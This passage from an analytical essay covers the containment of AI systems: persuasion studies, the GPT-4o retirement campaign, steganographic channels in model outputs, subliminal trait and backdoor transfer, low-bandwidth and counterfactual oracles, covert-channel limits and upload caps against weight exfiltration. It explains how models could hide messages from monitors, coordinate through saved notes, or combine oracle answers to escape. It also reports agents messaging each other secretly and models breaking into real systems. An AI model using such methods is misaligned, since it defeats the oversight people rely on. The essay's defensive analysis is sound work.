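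The third experiment had 420 participants, including a group that received only hints. The advisor was either right in all of the first four chats or wrong in all of them. In the fifth chat, it argued against the correct answer the participant had been most sure of. Among participants who had learned the right answer after each chat, 67% gave in to the advisor that had always been right, compared with 21% for the one that had always been wrong. Among those who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

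Oberman's assumption that reliance does not depend on the quality of advice is therefore wrong when people quickly learn whether the advice was right, but roughly correct when they do not. An engineer usually learns quickly whether a repair works, but not whether a new model is safe to connect.

People who received feedback also did not always act on what they had learned. In the first experiment, participants rated the consistently wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it still talked 61% of them out of their answer in the last chat, which was about a question they had been unsure of. They also could not tell whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. An operator who mistook deliberate deception for error might correct the answer and keep using the system.

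The pattern over time fits Oberman's model less well. In the fourth experiment, when an AI advisor disagreed with participants in the first chat, it persuaded them 83% of the time. After four chats in which it had been right, it persuaded them 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. A comparison that better accounted for whether the advisor was right showed a rise from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. They concluded that trust in AI advisors mostly starts high and falls when people see errors.

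If a new user already defers most of the time, resetting her to her starting level of deference offers little protection. The advisor in Oberman's example stops cultivating a user at 47% deference, so it would have no reason to cultivate her, but only because she has already given up most of her control.

However, the percentages don't measure ε directly, because the advisor argued its case and Oberman's model includes no arguments. A closer match is a group in the third experiment who saw only a message stating the supposedly correct answer. On the last question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Compliance without argument may therefore start low enough to have plenty of room to grow.

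Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. When an advisor flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of winning the disagreement were about 2.5 times as high. This fits the idea that some messages build reliance apart from their content, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and advisors may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree. Participants who enjoyed thinking hard about problems were harder to persuade, but those who said they knew more about the subject were not, so a laboratory should not assume that technical expertise will protect its staff.

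### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People's reliance on a system is easiest to see when they lose access to it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which ChatGPT users had relied on for more than a year, with GPT-5. Users objected so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

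By the time OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), but the campaign to save it was well organised. One petition had almost 21,000 signatures, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described people trying to recreate the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified 6,262 posts as being about collective action, about 11% of the posts it could sort by theme.

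Attachment was only part of the reason. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of an emotional bond in 27% of them. Other users relied on GPT-4o in a practical sense. They had spent months learning how to get good results from it and had built their work around it, so they lost time and money when it was suddenly removed. Some of their complaints about GPT-5 may have been correct.

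*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes attachment a safety problem. The campaign shows that users will oppose a model's removal, but it does not show that GPT-4o was trying to make them do so, or that their attachment grew with use as Oberman's rule describes. People who liked the model from the start would also have kept using it and protested its removal.

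The episode is better evidence about whether a limit will last. Nobody has tested Oberman's cap or reset on real users, but withdrawing a model drastically limits its influence, and in August 2025 the people under that influence got the withdrawal reversed. Oberman's guarantee requires a cap that the relationship cannot loosen, and he concedes that the people who enforce an institutional cap may be users themselves. At an AI laboratory they almost certainly would be. Engineers who depend on an internal model would be among the first to argue against restricting it, often for good practical reasons. A laboratory that wants such a limit to last should set it before its staff depend on the model, and give the power to lift it only to people who do not use that model in their own work.

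## Hidden content in messages that look ordinary

Even an operator who could never be persuaded would pass on content hidden in a model's output, because her job is to forward the model's reports, install its code and save its answers where other people and programs read them.

### Two prisoners and a warden

The theory of covert content starts from a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters through his agents and reads every one, hoping to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery. The prisoners expect forgeries, so they insist on a way to recognise each other's letters. They must then discuss the escape in letters that the warden finds harmless.

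In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) traced the problem to plans for verifying a ban on nuclear weapons tests. The messages would pass through a host, who had to be able to read them and confirm that they contained only the agreed information. The recipient had to be sure the host had not forged them. Suppose every message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever form arrives and finds the expected text, but a recipient who can tell the two forms apart learns one extra bit from the sender's choice.

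Simmons observed that the host would technically be right to conclude that the message had nothing hidden in it. The extra bit is in the sender's choice among valid forms, so reading the text more carefully would not reveal it. Simmons showed that some methods of signing digital messages leave so many valid forms that the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

### Sixteen replies that serve equally well

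Ordinary language also lets a writer choose among phrasings that mean the same thing. Suppose an engineer asks whether last night's job finished, and there are 16 true replies that differ only in phrasing and would serve her equally well. The choice among them can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits to anyone who knows what each phrasing stands for. At 100 such replies a day, that is 400 bits a day, while an oracle that answers one yes-or-no question a day sends at most 365 bits in a year.

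When a question has only one correct answer, a correct reply can carry hidden information only in its timing. For example, a system that may only print the number of failed jobs has one correct output. A wrong number could also carry hidden information, but an engineer could catch the error by counting the jobs.

The model may not use all 16 replies equally often. Suppose it normally gives one reply half the time and divides the other half evenly among the remaining 15. The entropy of its choice is then 2.95 bits, so a sender that keeps to those proportions can hide at most 2.95 bits per reply on average. It could hide the full 4 bits by using all 16 equally often, but the most common reply would then appear 6% of the time instead of 50%, and a warden who watches many replies might notice.

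### Cachin's measure of detectability

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, made the warden's task precise. (Steganography means hiding the fact that a message exists.) The warden has to decide between two hypotheses: that the messages come from the distribution of ordinary ones, P_C, or from the distribution of messages with hidden content, P_S. Cachin measured how far apart the two are by their relative entropy:

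D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

D is the average, over ordinary messages, of the logarithm of a ratio: how often message x occurs ordinarily, divided by how often it occurs when the sender is hiding content. For the sender that uses all 16 replies equally often, the favourite reply contributes 0.5 × log₂ (0.5 / 0.0625) = 1.5 and the other 15 together contribute −0.45, so D is about 1.05 bits per reply.

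This number, D, determines how quickly the warden can detect the hidden content. Suppose the replies are independent, and the warden knows both distributions and accepts a small, fixed rate of false alarms. In the long run, each further reply divides his chance of missing the hidden content by about 2 to the power D, which here is roughly 2. A few dozen replies would probably be enough for him to detect it.

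If the sender keeps to the usual proportions, the two distributions are identical, so every ratio in the formula is 1, every logarithm is 0, and D is zero. D is zero only when the distributions match exactly. In that case, no test of the messages can do better than guessing, however many of them the warden collects and however much computing power he has. Cachin showed that such perfectly secure schemes exist if the ordinary messages satisfy certain conditions.

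Messages can carry hidden content even when the value is zero, up to 2.95 bits per reply in the example. A designer therefore cannot take a clean statistical test as evidence that the channel is empty. Limiting the number of possible replies caps how much hidden content each one can carry, whether or not anyone can detect it.

### Who could be on the other end

The operator in this analogy is one of the warden's agents, who may carry messages between people without knowing that they are corresponding. The recipient could be an outside party. If an engineer publishes code that a model wrote, or sends its report to a customer, anyone who obtains a copy can look for a hidden message. But the outsider needs to know how the message is encoded. Someone who had tampered with the model's training could have arranged the encoding in advance, while a stranger would have to guess it.

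Another AI system might need less preparation. If the engineer pastes the report into a different company's assistant and asks for a summary, the two models could rely on the shared expectations that Schroeder de Witt describes.

A later copy of the same model shares even more, since it would tend to make the same choices in the same situation. The engineer can connect the two without noticing, by saving an answer in the project's notes and showing those notes to the model the next morning. This is a weakness in any plan to limit a model's influence by wiping its memory between sessions, because the wipe doesn't erase what the operator has saved.

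Current language models show early signs of being able to hide content in their outputs, according to Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

One model's output can also change another model that trains on it, without anyone composing or decoding a message. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a student model, another copy of the same original model, on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before the training.

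Later experiments mostly follow this design, often with about 10,000 lists, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) used 100,000 lists per teacher and asked the students which animal they loved. The original model named a cat 8% of the time, and students of a cat-loving teacher did so 42% of the time. But students of a teacher instructed to hate cats named a cat 39% of the time. The students had apparently picked up the topic of cats but not the teacher's attitude.

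For the colour crimson, the teacher's attitude did matter. Students called it their favourite 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 colours and found that preferences transferred strongly within groups of related colours. This looks like a rather imprecise way to send a particular message.

### Why the numbers carry a preference

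Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A language model represents its input internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can change the model's behaviour in a particular way. The researchers found that an instruction to love cats works largely like adding one such vector.

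The vector makes the teacher talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks when it continues a list. A student trained on those lists learns to imitate the changed choices by acquiring a similar vector, which makes the student talk about cats too. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the lists, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

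This would explain why the teacher and student usually have to come from the same base model (the model before any special training or instructions). In a different model, the vector for cats has different side effects on numbers, so the student can't reconstruct it from the lists. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested this with a teacher trained to count letters in text. A student built on another company's model scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's unrelated answers, compared with 9.8% without that training. The student was able to learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it directly on letter counting.

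Blank and colleagues could also partly predict which preferences would pass. For four of the 16 animals, the vector never made the original model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. Other differences remain puzzling. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a preference for whales passed through summaries of news stories almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

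### Skills, triggers and a willingness to cheat

A fondness for owls is harmless, so Dubiński and colleagues tested traits that a laboratory would care about. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Its student models were trained only on lists of numbers, but they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's. A behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger is called a backdoor, and an inspector who doesn't know the trigger could easily miss it.

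In another test, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at a chess task that a model can win only by cheating. Students trained on the teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers without the tendency did so in at most 7.3%.

These students received more information than an operator sees. For each number, they were given the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely continuations, not just the one it chose. When the researchers used only the finished lists for the French backdoor, they needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training. Letter counting transferred more easily through plain text. A student trained on 11,000 of the teacher's written answers to unrelated requests improved from 27.3% to 59.8%.

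Subliminal learning uses a lot of data by the standards of a restricted channel. Ten three-digit numbers hold at most about 100 bits, so 10,000 such lists hold at most about a million. An oracle limited to ten bits a day would need more than 270 years to send that much. A cap on output would therefore be a good defence against subliminal learning, but not when a laboratory trains one model on another's outputs, because it then transfers this much data deliberately.

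A model can also pass on a preference through the scores it gives. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a student wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored each attempt. The student trained to get higher scores and never saw anything the judge had written. Of 48 combinations of models, animals and materials, 46 were usable, and in 17 of those the student's preference moved clearly towards the judge's. The shifts were small. In one of the 17, students whose judges preferred different animals differed by about 7% in the relative likelihood of the two animals' names. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. Still, restricting an untrusted model to grading other models' work leaves it with an output channel.

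### How fragile the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that subliminal learning can dependably transmit anything. LoRA is a training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on instead. As the add-on got larger, the transfer grew stronger and then weaker. It vanished when they trained the whole model instead.

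The effect also depended on the surrounding text. Students trained with a standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers when the instruction was present, but in about 13% when the researchers left it out. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

This is good evidence that the effect would often fail in ordinary use without anyone trying to prevent it, but weaker evidence that large laboratories are safe from it. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models through the company's training service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service works. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much the effect matters in commercial training, where the datasets are larger and more varied.

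For now, the risk is probably greatest when a laboratory trains a new version of a model on an older version's outputs and both start from the same base model. A filter that looks for suspicious content would find none in a list of numbers. Removing the older model's reasons to influence anyone would not help either, because the transfer can happen without the older model trying to pass anything on. A more direct remedy is to start the new version from a different base model, or to train it on outputs from a model with a different base.

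### A channel missing from the design

These calculations cover only the channels that someone thought to include. In 2026, OpenAI found that AI agents in its training and test runs had been leaving each other messages through a shared internal service meant to supply software packages.

A designer who measured those agents' answers perfectly could still have got the wrong total, because the leakage bound covers only the channels on the designer's list. Cachin's measure compares only messages that somebody collects, so a message on an unlisted channel doesn't need to look ordinary. Before calculating capacities, a laboratory therefore has to find out what its systems can write to and who else can read it. Shared services deserve particular attention because engineers build them to be reachable from many places and tend to think of them as infrastructure rather than as channels for messages.

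### When undetectability fails

Results about undetectable messages rest on assumptions that may not hold in a given laboratory. The sender needs enough outputs to choose from. If few outputs are permitted or the question determines the answer, the sender must either send very little hidden information or depart from its usual habits, which makes D greater than zero. Its messages must also match its usual outputs for each kind of question, because a phrase that is common overall may still look odd in reply to a question about a failed job.

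The sender and recipient also need something in common. Schroeder de Witt cites work showing that capable agents, given strong enough assumptions about what they share, can build channels that a monitor with realistic computing power cannot detect. The agents do not always need a secret key, provided the messages have enough entropy. This guarantee is weaker than a relative entropy of zero, because a monitor with unlimited computing power might still detect the channel.

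Both kinds of guarantee assume a passive warden, who reads the letters but does not alter them. An operator who rewrites a model's answer before passing it on breaks that assumption. The operator could also pose as the recipient to see whether the model responds. But the prisoners in the story insisted on a way to recognise forgeries, and Schroeder de Witt argues that agents could defeat this kind of test in the same way if they can authenticate each other.

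Cachin's measure assumes that the warden knows what ordinary messages look like. Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody knows this for a language model's written reasoning. To collect a sample of reasoning without hidden content, a laboratory would already have to know which examples had none. It could not safely use a sample from another model either, because normal reasoning varies a good deal between models. Odd wording is a poor sign of hidden content, because harmless quirks of training can also produce it.

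Anwar and colleagues instead watch what the recipient does. Hidden content is useful only if it changes someone's actions, so they compare the recipient with a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code. Suppose both score 40% on a programming test, and reading a message raises the recipient's score to 80% but the trusted agent's only to 50%. The recipient gained 40 points and the trusted agent gained 10. They call the 30-point difference the steganographic gap, and it suggests the message held something only the recipient could use. This method can work even when D is zero, because it does not require the message to look unusual.

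In the controlled experiments, the gap varied systematically with the encoding's strength and the monitor's ability. Outside an experiment, the laboratory has to guess which task the hidden content would help with. It also needs a trusted agent about as capable as the recipient, because otherwise a gap might reflect only a difference in skill between the two.

This comparison also requires access to the recipient, which a laboratory has when the recipient is a later copy of its own model, but not when it is a stranger who has downloaded a report. Schroeder de Witt adds that the recipient's behaviour may not be visible in time to prevent harm. For example, if a billing service leaks a diagnosis to an insurer, the first visible sign may be the letter refusing the patient cover.

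## Limiting how much gets through: answer lists, rate caps and one-way links

A laboratory often can't tell whether a model's answer has something hidden in it, but it can decide in advance which answers the model may give. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed this design for systems that might be far more intelligent than their users, and called it a low-bandwidth oracle.

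### An oracle with one way out

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst case rather than trying to estimate how persuasive an advanced system would be. In that case, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escaping earns it more reward than anything else, and at least one of its possible outputs would eventually get it released.

In their model, the oracle makes a single decision. Someone asks a question, and the oracle picks an output from o₁, o₂, … oₙ and e. Most outputs end the episode, but e leads to the oracle's release and earns the maximum reward. The model doesn't specify how e works. It could be a threat, a bribe, or an answer that changes the world in a way that later frees the oracle. Any oracle that maximises its reward will choose e.

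In the low-bandwidth version, the users write a list L of permitted answers and leave e off it. The oracle would still earn more from e, but it can only choose the best answer on the list. The shortest useful list has two answers, yes and no.

In one of their examples, the oracle must predict which company on a list will have the best-performing shares over the next week. When the week is over, it receives a reward of (N − r)/(N − 1), where N is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's actual rank. With 101 companies, choosing the best performer earns 1, the 26th earns 0.75 and the worst earns 0.

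An answer chosen from the list can still change the outcome it predicts, since investors who hear a company's name may buy its shares and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had stayed silent. They warn most strongly against questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. An oracle asked which of ten small banks will fail first could start a run on any of them by naming it.

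The design also makes the oracle much less useful, because users have to think of every candidate answer themselves. An oracle that picks the best repair from a list of 1,024 cannot suggest one that nobody thought of.

### Two safe answers that make a dangerous one

Suppose the users are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle would choose from 32 safe answers, but together they could produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and the users have not established that all of these are safe.

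For example, suppose one of 1,024 files, arranged in 32 folders of 32, has a fault. One oracle names the folder, another names the file, and the engineers replace that file with an old backup. The fault is in folder 6, but file 9 in folder 20 controls the machine's network access, and its old backup would leave the connection open. The answers "folder 20" and "file 9" would together get the machine connected, though either alone would do no harm.

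If the engineers wait for both answers before checking anything, the folder oracle can output 20, the file oracle can output 9, and both get the reward for escaping. The oracles may not need to communicate if each can work out which combination opens the connection.

Now suppose the engineers test the named folder on a separate machine before asking for a file. If the folder oracle names folder 20, they find that the folder works properly, give the oracle no reward and never ask the second question. Its best answer is therefore 6, and it has no freedom to choose another because only the true answer passes the check. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the best questions split into small parts whose answers users can verify one at a time.

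They add that there is no problem if users can verify the first half, but this claim seems slightly too strong. If the fault were in folder 20, an honest folder oracle would supply half of the dangerous message, and the file oracle could complete it by naming file 9. The engineers should therefore also check the file before restoring its backup.

A single oracle that answers many questions could combine its own answers in the same way. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by requiring an episodic reward, so that the oracle gains nothing from events after the current question. Without that condition, capping the length of each answer does little to limit the total information sent. A 5-bit answer every day comes to 1,825 bits a year, or about 250 words of English.

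### How short is short enough?

Writing out every permitted answer is laborious, so Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest estimating the length K of the shortest dangerous message and permitting everything shorter. They give no method for estimating K, and they accept that users who are unsure of it may have to use a much smaller list than they would like.

It is hard to see what experiment would settle the matter. If a 40-bit message persuades someone to release a system, then K is at most 40, but the laboratory finds this out only once the system has been released. If no message works, the test shows only that this system found nothing that worked on these readers, and a more capable system might. The cap on words and speed described earlier doesn't help much either, because its 51-word messages still shifted people's opinions and the researchers tested nothing shorter.

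A more basic difficulty is that K depends on the question. When an operator asks whether a model is safe to connect to the network and will act on the answer, K is one bit, and no message is short enough to be safe. So a laboratory could not measure K once and apply it to every question.

Users don't need K if they read every answer on the list and think about what each would lead them to do. At one minute per answer, a 5-bit list takes about half an hour and a 10-bit list takes 17 hours. A 20-bit list has more than a million answers and would take two years without a break. The practical limit for lists that people check by hand is about 10 bits, so engineers who want a paragraph of explanation need another kind of protection.

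### The Orange Book and its successors

Security engineers have set numerical limits on hidden communication since the 1980s. In 1983 the US Department of Defense's computer security centre published criteria for trusted computer systems, usually called the Orange Book, and the department adopted them as a standard in 1985. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, covers programs that leak classified data through shared storage or timing.

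The chapter calls a covert channel's bandwidth "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second. Many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Wherever possible, systems were also supposed to be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

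These limits are looser than those proposed for an oracle. One bit per second is 86,400 bits a day, enough for nearly 12,000 words of English. Even a channel too slow to need recording could carry more than 1,000 words a day.

In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a companion to the Orange Book, Gligor (1993) conceded that no specific policy justified the figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. He argued that the right limit depends on what the system protects.

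Gligor described a system that holds 10,000 satellite images of crops, each of about 2.1 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak one image in roughly 200 seconds. After an hour it would have leaked 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and anyone who kept using it would probably be caught. Gligor considered the threat negligible. He noted, however, that the source of the images might be more secret than the images themselves, in which case trusted software should handle information about the source separately.

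His other example is a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in under 11 minutes and is exposed for the rest of the session. Gligor suggested 0.002 bits per second instead, at which leaking a key takes nearly nine hours, longer than the session lasts. The rates he accepted in the two examples differ by a factor of five million.

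The current US catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets no numerical limit on the bandwidth of covert channels. Its control SC-31 asks organisations to look for possible covert channels and estimate the maximum bandwidth of each. Organisations can also test which channels an attacker could exploit, measure their bandwidth on the working system, and reduce it to a value they choose. NIST adds that completely removing covert channels, especially timing channels, is usually impossible without a serious loss of performance.

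Leaving the number to the organisation fits Gligor's argument, but it also lets an organisation choose none. According to CSF Tools' reference page *SC-31*, the control is not in NIST's low, moderate or high baseline, the standard sets of controls from which organisations start. An AI laboratory could therefore follow even the high baseline without looking for covert channels.

### Blurring the clock

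The surest remedy in Gligor's guide is to stop programs from sharing anything they could signal with. For example, a system can give each security level a fixed portion of memory, so that no program can detect a program at another level filling its portion. However, some memory then sits idle while programs at other levels run short.

Where programs have to share a resource, designers can add noise. Many operating systems number programs in the order they start. If one program starts two others and there is a gap between their numbers, something else started in between, so a sender can signal a 1 by starting a program and a 0 by doing nothing. Gligor put the bandwidth of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random can make the bandwidth negligible and adds almost no overhead.

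A timing channel is useful only to a recipient who can measure time accurately. "Fuzzy time" gives programs a clock that runs irregularly relative to real time, which makes a short delay harder to distinguish from a slightly longer one. On a VAX computer, it slowed the system by only 5% or 6%. Another method runs dummy programs that interfere with the signal at random. This can remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's bandwidth, but it also slows the machine. Even with a 75% reduction, a 64-bit key still gets out, though it takes four times as long.

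Designers can also leave a channel open and record its use, hoping to deter people from leaking data through it. The records rarely show what leaked, because a sender can first encrypt the data so that it looks like noise.

An oracle's answers are slow enough for a simpler approach. If a separate computer holds each answer and displays it at noon, the operator learns nothing from when the model answered that morning. The model could still signal by failing to answer, so the computer should display "no" whenever it has received nothing by noon. The operator has to wait for her answer, and the delay doesn't protect her from the answer's content.

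### Links that carry data one way

A one-way link can be very fast, but it carries data in only one direction. In a typical design, the sending machine has a light source and the receiving machine has only a light sensor, so software on the receiving side cannot send anything back.

A one-way link protects different things depending on its direction. A link into a secure network lets staff load files without opening a route for secrets to leave. A link out of a boxed model's computer lets answers leave, but nobody outside can use the link to send the model commands or tell it whether its last message worked.

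Reliable transfer normally needs some traffic in the other direction, because the sender waits for a receipt before deleting its copy. If the secure side sends the receipt, it can signal to the outside by varying the delay. Engineers can put a buffer between the two sides that accepts each message, sends the receipt itself after a partly random delay, and passes the message on later. The secure side then has only loose control over the timing, but it can still refuse messages until the buffer is full, which the sender will notice. The alternative is to send everything several times without receipts.

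A one-way link is a poor fit for an operator who asks the system questions, because she needs traffic in both directions. If one link carries her questions and another carries the answers, she connects the two herself, and information still flows both ways. One-way links make more sense for a model in training, which could receive a stored copy of the web over an inward link without being able to write to the real web. Even then, staff would need some outward channel to monitor the training.

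### Caps that protect model weights

AI laboratories have begun to limit outgoing data to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, noted that weights are far larger than most secrets, such as source code or a dissident's emails, so a cap on total uploads might protect them even from an attacker who fully controlled the servers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of a single wire that can carry 100 gigabytes a day, through which an attacker would need at least ten days to send a terabyte of weights.

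Short secrets get no such protection:

| Secret | Rate | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 1 terabyte | 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days |
| One satellite image, 2.1 million bits | 10,000 bits per second | 3.5 minutes |
| 256-bit key | 1 bit per second | 256 seconds |
| 64-bit key | 0.1 bits per second | 10.7 minutes |
| 64-bit key | 0.002 bits per second | 8.9 hours |
| Yes or no | 0.1 bits per second | 10 seconds |

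At one megabyte per second, sending out the weights would take 11.6 days, but sending out a 256-bit key would take only 32 millionths of a second. At one bit per second, the weights would take about 250,000 years.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had introduced "preliminary" limits of this kind. It hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief would find it very hard to remove the model weights before someone noticed. To set the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also made it better at detecting intrusions. In its fuller report, Anthropic added that weights might one day have to move to networks with no outside connection.

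Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the same limits also protect against the company's own model. They would make it harder for Claude Opus 4.6 to copy its weights out, the report argued, and make employees more likely to notice a job using unusual amounts of bandwidth.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) go further in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. They would keep the weights in "enclaves" inside an isolated network and have hardware enforce the limit on outgoing data, so that the limit holds even if every other defence fails. Anything over the limit would have to leave on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

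The method works only if the weights are much larger than the model's legitimate output, as Thiergart and colleagues state. A company with many customers may not meet that condition. If it had to send out 800 gigabytes of text a day, the cap couldn't be lower than that, and a thief who used the whole allowance could remove a terabyte in 30 hours.

Compressing its output would let the company set a lower cap. Computers usually store English at 8 bits per character, although each character carries only about 1.22 bits of information by the estimate given earlier. A perfect compressor would shrink the company's 800 gigabytes to about 122, and the theft would then take eight days. The company could also divide its customers among several sites, each with a smaller cap, though this would not stop someone who had broken into all of them.

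A patient thief might stay within normal traffic. A comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes a hypothetical attack that hides 128 bytes in each customer's session. With a billion sessions a month, a 640-gigabyte model would leak in about five months, and no single session would look large. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore combines caps with checks on the model's outputs. It also recommends that every message leaving a server match an incoming request, so that a theft can't begin without a request from outside. This rule would also stop a model from writing to an operator unprompted.

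These limits don't help if the data can take another path. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside company's misconfigured test environment gave Claude models access to the internet, and they broke into real computer systems.

A cap of one megabyte per second is far too loose to protect a reader, even if it works perfectly, because it lets through the information in more than 20,000 replies of 50 words every second. Some ways of saving bandwidth could even make influence harder to detect. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models outside would carry out. But a short plan can have large consequences, and a reviewer outside the enclave would no longer see the reasoning behind it. A laboratory that adopts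 these measures should therefore inspect the reasoning inside the enclave before any answers or plans leave.

### What the system learns about its readers

A laboratory can also limit what goes into the system. A model that isn't given information about who is reading, what she cares about or whether yesterday's argument worked has less information to use in influencing her. The adversary in the two-square game, for instance, needed each choice as input before placing its next reward.

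Restricting the information that reaches a model may help only a little in a single conversation. Tailoring political arguments to individuals added little to their effect, so an argument that works on most people will probably work on an operator the model knows nothing about. The restriction should help more against a model that adjusts its approach over many conversations, because the model can't find out which approach succeeded.

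The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the uncertainty in that system by at most one bit more than it could with no information. Like the bound on output, this limit holds however intelligent the controller is, and it has the same weakness, because the amount of uncertainty removed doesn't measure harm. A model that has prepared one argument for a cautious engineer and another for a careless one needs only a single bit, indicating which engineer is on duty, to choose the right argument.

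The restriction is also difficult to apply. Public training text already gives a model a lot of information about people, perhaps including particular researchers who publish their work. Each question adds more, because its spelling, tone and arrival time give clues about who wrote it. Operators could limit each question to 10 bits by choosing from 1,024 prepared ones, but then they could not ask anything new.

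Incoming material can also do harm by carrying text written to mislead or take over the model. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until both software and people have examined it, though they admit that nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks by skilled adversaries. An operator's own notes should get the same treatment if a model wrote part of them.

Some of the information is easy to withhold. An engineer who wants a fault repaired has to supply the code and the error logs, but she can remove her colleagues' names and the record of who approved which change, since the repair requires little of that. The model will be worse at matching its explanations to her level of knowledge, so she may have to ask again.

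Other uses depend on the model knowing its users well. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what people want without a written definition, so users could ask for things they would recognise only on seeing them. In one example, a funder asks which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. She pays for the oracle's choice and for another picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Her judgement can be entirely subjective, so the oracle has to predict her opinion, which it can't do if she has kept her tastes from it. But an oracle rewarded this way also gains if it can change her opinion.

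## Designing the system so that influencing the reader earns it nothing

Withholding information about a reader makes her harder to influence, but the oracle still has an incentive to influence her. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a design, the counterfactual oracle, that removes this incentive. Unlike the low-bandwidth oracle, it isn't limited to short answers.

### A reward only for answers that nobody reads

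One way to stop an oracle from gaining reward by influencing its reader is to switch it off, without reward, before anyone reads its answer. But then it gets no reward for a correct answer either, so it has no incentive to give one.

The counterfactual oracle solves this by hiding a few answers at random. Suppose an engineer asks how many hours next week's data transfer will take. After the oracle answers, a random draw determines whether the answer is hidden. In one case in a hundred, say, a computer stores the answer where nobody can read it, waits for the transfer to finish, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. In the other 99 cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before the engineer reads the answer.

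The oracle answers before the draw, so it can't prepare one answer for the computer and another for the engineer. A message that would persuade her to release the system is useless to it. If she reads the message, the reward is already zero, and if an erasure hides it, there is nobody to persuade. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

F is the quantity the engineer asked about, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome scores highest on average by reporting its actual expected value for F. One example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

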